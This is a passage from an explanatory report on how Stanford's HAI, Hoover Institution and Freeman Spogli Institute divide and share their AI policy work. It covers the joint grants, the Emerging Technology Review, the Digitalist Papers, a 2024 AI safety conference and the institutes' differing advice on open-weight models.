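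Both explanations could be true. The Washington Post reported, according to Michigan Public, that the Observatory had struggled to raise money in an increasingly hostile climate. If so, the attacks helped cause the shortage that Stanford blamed. Stanford denied that it was closing the group because of pressure, but it did not claim that pressure had no effect. Either way, the group lost its leaders and the election project ended.

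HAI took over only a small part of this work. Pfefferkorn had already been studying faked evidence in court and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and she said the HAI post would let her spend more time on AI's effects on society (Pfefferkorn, 2024, *New Role at Stanford*). She later co-wrote a report on the abuse images, which recommended that Congress create a legal safe harbor for companies testing whether their models can produce them (Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Companies want to run these tests but risk prosecution if one succeeds. The rest of the Observatory's child safety work stayed with Hancock at FSI.

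### Moves in and out of government

Kahl has had more power over policy than most of the scholars here, but he used it as a government official. At the Pentagon he oversaw the 2022 National Defense Strategy, which made competition with China the military's main concern. He also led the department's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. His career gives FSI a director who knows how the Pentagon makes decisions and whom to call there, but it isn't evidence that FSI's research shaped the strategy.

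Reich, now an associate director of HAI, took leave from Stanford in 2024–25 to serve as a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, the government body set up to test advanced AI models. That role could have let him influence the agency's work directly, but what he advised isn't in his biography, and any advice would have been his own rather than HAI's.

Michael Kratsios, who became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025, is the best-placed former HAI fellow. HAI made him a distinguished visiting fellow in April 2024, together with Susan Rice, who had been President Biden's domestic policy adviser (Stanford HAI (2024)). Appointing one prominent figure from each party a few months before an election was sensible, since HAI would know someone senior whichever side won.

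But Kratsios had already been the US chief technology officer in President Trump's first term, so he hardly needed Stanford to get the job. His fellowship is good evidence that HAI could reach the White House. Showing influence would require a decision that followed HAI's advice and that Kratsios would probably not have made otherwise. There is no such decision in the public record of his fellowship.

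## Joint research, events and policy papers

In April 2026, HAI and Hoover's Technology Policy Accelerator invited Stanford scholars to apply for small grants to study AI and geopolitics. The arrangement is typical of how the three institutes work together. HAI and Hoover provide the money and publicity, and many of the scholars also have posts at FSI.

### The 2026 grants

HAI and Hoover offered one-year grants in two sizes, up to $25,000 and up to $100,000. Every team needed at least one leader from a technical field and one from the social sciences or humanities. Winners have to write a scholarly article and something for policymakers, such as a brief or an op-ed, and present their results at an HAI or Hoover event. HAI's staff help with the policy writing, according to Stanford HAI and the Hoover Institution's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics*.

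Applicants had until May 1 to submit a three-page proposal. Suggested topics included using AI to catch sanctions evasion and measuring how well export controls work. The institutes promised decisions by July 1 and announced three winners on August 10, the first day of that year's boot camp. Each team received $100,000, according to Stanford HAI's *New Stanford Grants Tackle AI's Impact on Global Security and Geopolitics* (2026), which lists no small grants.

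Zegart and Mykel Kochenderfer, an aeronautics professor and HAI senior fellow, will build AI agents that look for secret nuclear programs. Researchers have already shown that AI can help find signs of such programs in satellite images, which are far too numerous to check by hand. The new agents will also search videos, photographs and documents in several languages. The team plans a standard test of the system's reliability. A false report of a secret nuclear site could do serious diplomatic harm.

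Michael Tomz, a political scientist, and Diyi Yang, a computer scientist, want to know why people in China are so much more enthusiastic about AI than Americans are. They will build CrossInterviewer, an AI tool that interviews people in Chinese or English and adapts its questions to their answers. The interviews will cover AI in general, AI at work, and whether developers should release their models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run or modify a model. Frank answers may be harder to get in China, where people could be wary of criticizing a technology their government promotes.

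The third project is about AI agents in government decisions. Interest groups can use agents to write public comments in bulk, and agencies can use other agents to summarize the comments before an official reads them. Jennifer Pan, a communication professor, and Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist, will study this process using past US-China trade cases. They want to see whether using an American or a Chinese model changes what the agents write and which points the summaries include. Of the three projects, this one comes closest to a specific policy choice: whether people who use AI in government and politics should have to disclose the model behind it.

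The social scientist on each team has a tie to FSI, though FSI did not fund the grants. Zegart is a senior fellow there. According to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Jennifer Pan*, Pan is also a senior fellow and is affiliated with the Tech Impact and Policy Center, formerly the Cyber Policy Center. Tomz is affiliated with CISAC and with FSI's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL), according to CDDRL's *Michael Tomz*.

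Zegart's award is a little awkward because she has a senior role at both funders and spoke for them when the Hoover Institution announced the winners. The institutes promised in their call to review proposals on merit, but neither institute's announcement identifies the reviewers or indicates whether she stepped aside. She may well have done so, and an expert on intelligence is an obvious person to lead a project on nuclear monitoring, but the institutes could easily have explained how they chose.

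The projects run until July 31, 2027, so they have no findings yet.

### The Stanford Emerging Technology Review

The *Stanford Emerging Technology Review*, the yearly primer for policymakers, is a much larger project, and more than 100 Stanford scholars now take part. It began in 2023 after Rice gathered professors from across campus for a series of lunches and then a dinner at her house, according to Axios' *Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more*.

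The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's official partners are Hoover, the School of Engineering and HAI, but Hoover leads. Two of the three co-chairs, Rice and Zegart, represent Hoover, and the third is Jennifer Widom, the dean of engineering. Lin directs the review and Martin Giles is its managing editor, and its website lists both as Hoover fellows. Fei-Fei Li of HAI sits on the faculty council. FSI is not a partner, although Lin and Zegart have posts there. The outside advisers include Eric Schmidt and C3.ai's Thomas Siebel. Rice sits on C3.ai's board.

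The third edition came out in January 2026 and covers ten technologies, including AI, robotics, semiconductors and quantum technology, which has its own chapter for the first time. A tenured professor leads the work on each technology and presents it to colleagues at a seminar, while postdocs and students interview other faculty and draft background material. Each chapter starts with the basics, then covers recent advances and what may come next, and ends with the issues policymakers will face.

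*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (Stanford University, 2026) contains no policy recommendations. In the foreword, Rice, Widom and Zegart explain that Washington is already "littered with reports" whose advice nobody remembers, and that they want successive generations of officials to be able to use theirs. Leaving out recommendations also makes it easier for more than 100 scholars with different politics to put their names to one book.

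In the foreword, though, the co-chairs do take sides. They want the United States to stay ahead of China and argue that only the federal government can pay for enough basic research. They report that federal spending on research and development fell from 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.66 percent in 2016, and that China could overtake the US in basic research by the end of the decade. The argument is reasonable, but the 2016 figure is a decade old, and Stanford is among the universities that would gain from more federal money.

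The foreword draws some of its evidence from a joint study by HAI and Hoover. In April 2025, Zegart and Emerson Johnston published a white paper on the researchers behind DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose language model had surprised Washington that winter. They found that more than half of the leading researchers had studied and trained entirely in China. The co-chairs cite this as a sign that the world's best scientists no longer automatically come to America. The finding is good evidence that China can train top researchers at home, but it doesn't show how many of them would have gone abroad in earlier years, and DeepSeek may not be typical of Chinese AI.

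The paper is described as a "Hoover Institution study" in the text of the foreword but credited to both Hoover's accelerator and HAI in the endnote. The institutes share so many people that even the scholars involved can be imprecise about which institute did what.

Rice, Widom and Zegart launched the review's 2026 edition at the US Capitol on January 28 with Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, and Dave McCormick, a Republican from Pennsylvania. Over the previous year, the review's experts had briefed people in Congress, the White House, the Commerce and Defense Departments and the intelligence agencies. According to the Hoover Institution, Widom said at the launch that about a third of officials' questions had been about AI two years earlier, and that "now it seems to be 95% AI." The other nine technologies in the review may be getting less attention than intended.

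Hoover also uses the review to teach congressional staff, though it no longer has a role in running the AI boot camp. Hoover says it and the School of Engineering offer a one-day seminar at Stanford with lectures, laboratory visits and a talk by Rice and Widom, and that Hoover pays for the staffers' flights. The seminar covers all ten technologies, and HAI is not listed as an organizer.

### The Digitalist Papers

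All three institutes helped produce the first volume of *The Digitalist Papers*, a set of essays on AI and democracy published in September 2024. Its title alludes to the Federalist Papers. Rice led the project with Nathaniel Persily of the Cyber Policy Center, Alex Pentland of HAI and Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The lab, which is part of HAI, ran the initiative. The volume had 19 contributors, according to Project Liberty Institute (2024), which collaborated with Stanford on it.

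The editors offered "an array of possible futures" without trying to agree on a program. At the launch, the Hoover Institution described essays by two of its fellows, both skeptical of controls on AI. The economist John Cochrane argued that regulators and experts have never correctly predicted the social effects of a new technology, so governments should mostly wait for problems to appear before writing rules. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh worried about the companies' own rules. He expected chatbots' answers to political questions to influence elections, and he wanted companies to let users decide what the software will write instead of building in guardrails that could hide political bias.

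Rice's view was closer to Cochrane's. She put herself "in the 'run hard and fast' category" and favored light regulation while people learn what AI does. At the launch of the technology review in 2023, she had similarly warned reporters against early limits that America's adversaries would not adopt. She also worried that parts of the United States would have no say over AI, or no access to it.

Cochrane wants regulators to wait for evidence, but governments can learn from experience only if someone records what goes wrong. AI companies have reasons to keep their failures quiet. A duty to report serious incidents would supply that evidence, and HAI proposed one the following March.

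The second volume, published in December 2025, has 21 essays on how very advanced AI could change the economy. Its authors include the economists David Autor and Joseph Stiglitz. Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”* credits the series to the lab, HAI and Project Liberty Institute, and doesn't mention Hoover or FSI. This may be because the lab specializes in economics and needed less help from political scientists and lawyers for a volume on that subject.

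### The 2024 conference on AI safety

Hoover and HAI hosted a half-day conference on AI safety at Hoover on April 15, 2024. Governments had just begun setting up institutes to test advanced AI models, and the organizers wanted to hear from the people doing the work. They thought the public argument between those who feared human extinction and those who mocked "doomers" had drawn attention away from that work, according to the Hoover Institution's *The Policy Challenge of AI Safety* (2024).

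FSI was not a host of the event, where the speakers included Elizabeth Kelly, head of the new US AI Safety Institute; Oliver Ilott, her British counterpart; and Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of the best-known voices on AI's dangers, joined by video from Montreal. Schmidt, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Marietje Schaake, who had posts at both HAI and the Cyber Policy Center, also spoke.

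HAI held its own symposium on AI policy the next morning, with a panel of the heads of the American, British and Japanese safety institutes. Schaake helped open it, according to the program for Stanford HAI's *AI+Policy Symposium* (2024). Holding the events on consecutive days meant officials from London could attend both on one trip. Hoover's event focused on catastrophic risk, while HAI subtitled its event "A Global Stocktaking" and invited the president of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, to give the keynote.

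Two of the conference's speakers, Schmidt and the historian Philip Zelikow, a Hoover senior fellow, later co-wrote *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), which Hoover published in December 2024. The report argued that governments had come to treat AI safety as checking companies' products. It said the United States and its allies should also prepare for hostile uses of AI, with their own plans for intelligence and defense.

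### Open models and the AI Action Plan

Three months later, on March 15, 2025, HAI gave the federal government rather different advice when the Trump administration asked the public what to put in its AI Action Plan. HAI filed its response with two other Stanford groups, the Center for Research on Foundation Models and the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab. One recipient was the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios, the former HAI fellow, began leading that year.

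Stanford HAI (2025) began by asking the government to protect access to open models, whose weights anyone can download, and to avoid broad restrictions on them, arguing that China would develop its own models regardless. It cited DeepSeek as an example of how openness speeds up progress. HAI also argued that other countries would come to depend on Chinese models if American developers held back.

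Zelikow and his co-authors were more worried. They saw "special risks" in powerful open models and thought governments should at least be able to evaluate the dangers independently before developers deploy the models, according to the Hoover Institution. The concern is serious because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

The two positions overlap. HAI also wanted safeguards against misuse and more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test AI models. A government could follow both sets of advice by testing the most powerful open models before release and restricting only those that prove dangerous. The two disagree mainly about the default, with HAI putting the burden of proof on those who would restrict a model and the Hoover essay giving more weight to what the government knows before a model is released.

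Zelikow and his colleagues wanted governments to have their own capacity to test models, whereas HAI put much of its effort into protecting outside researchers. It proposed requiring companies to offer safe harbors, or protection from legal action and account bans, to people who test their models in good faith. It also wanted the Justice Department to promise not to prosecute these testers. Riana Pfefferkorn later proposed applying a similar idea to testing for child abuse images, an especially difficult case.

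Most of HAI's other requests concerned domestic policy:

- Developers should disclose more about their business practices, the resources they use to build models and the models' risks.
- A reporting system should collect cases of harm, such as a medical AI's wrong diagnosis, much as the Food and Drug Administration already collects reports on medical products.
- Agencies should keep their chief AI officers, give them more to do than check compliance, and hire more technical staff.
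- Federal officials should share expertise with the states, which had introduced more than 700 AI bills in 2024, and offer voluntary standards that leave states free to make their own rules.

HAI and Hoover agree most strongly on research. The filing asked for steady federal funding of basic science and for the National AI Research Resource, which HAI has long promoted. Rice, Widom and Zegart described universities' shortage of computing power in the 2026 technology review. In 2024, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips for research, while Meta planned to buy 350,000. The review proposed no remedy because it does not make recommendations.

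### Who covers what

The table shows each institute's part in the joint projects.

| Project | Hoover | HAI | FSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stanford Emerging Technology Review*, from 2023 | leads, with the School of Engineering | partner | scholars only |
| AI safety conference, April 2024 | host | host | one speaker |
| *Digitalist Papers*, volume 1, September 2024 | director co-led it | its Digital Economy Lab ran it | Cyber Policy Center scholar co-led it |
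| DeepSeek white paper, April 2025 | publisher | publisher | one author is a senior fellow |
| *Digitalist Papers*, volume 2, December 2025 | no credit | ran and supported it | no credit |
| AI and geopolitics grants, 2026 | funder | funder | scholars on all teams |

HAI handles most of the technical and domestic work because it has the computer scientists. Its advice to the White House was mainly about how American agencies should oversee and use AI. The August 2026 boot camp had the same emphasis, with sessions on healthcare, education and public services.

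Hoover concentrates on competition with China and on defense. It also seems to be the best of the three at getting the attention of senators and intelligence officials, and Rice's career probably helps.

FSI studies international security and the governance of digital technology. Its main contribution to these projects is scholars with expertise in Chinese censorship, nuclear weapons and European regulation. FSI does more under its own name elsewhere, for example through CISAC's postdoctoral fellowship on AI and nuclear command.

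The institutes' work overlaps most on China. Two of the three grants compare China with the United States, and HAI cited Chinese competition to argue for domestic policies, namely open models and research funding. The institutes also overlap on nuclear security, where Zegart's grant brings together an HAI engineer and a scholar affiliated with all three.

The institutes rarely give joint advice. The technology review avoids recommendations, and *The Digitalist Papers* presents its contributors' individual views. HAI scholars and Hoover fellows wrote separate, conflicting recommendations for specific government action on open models. The 2026 grants could change this a little, because the winners must develop recommendations with both institutes' support, though the advice will still be the scholars' own.
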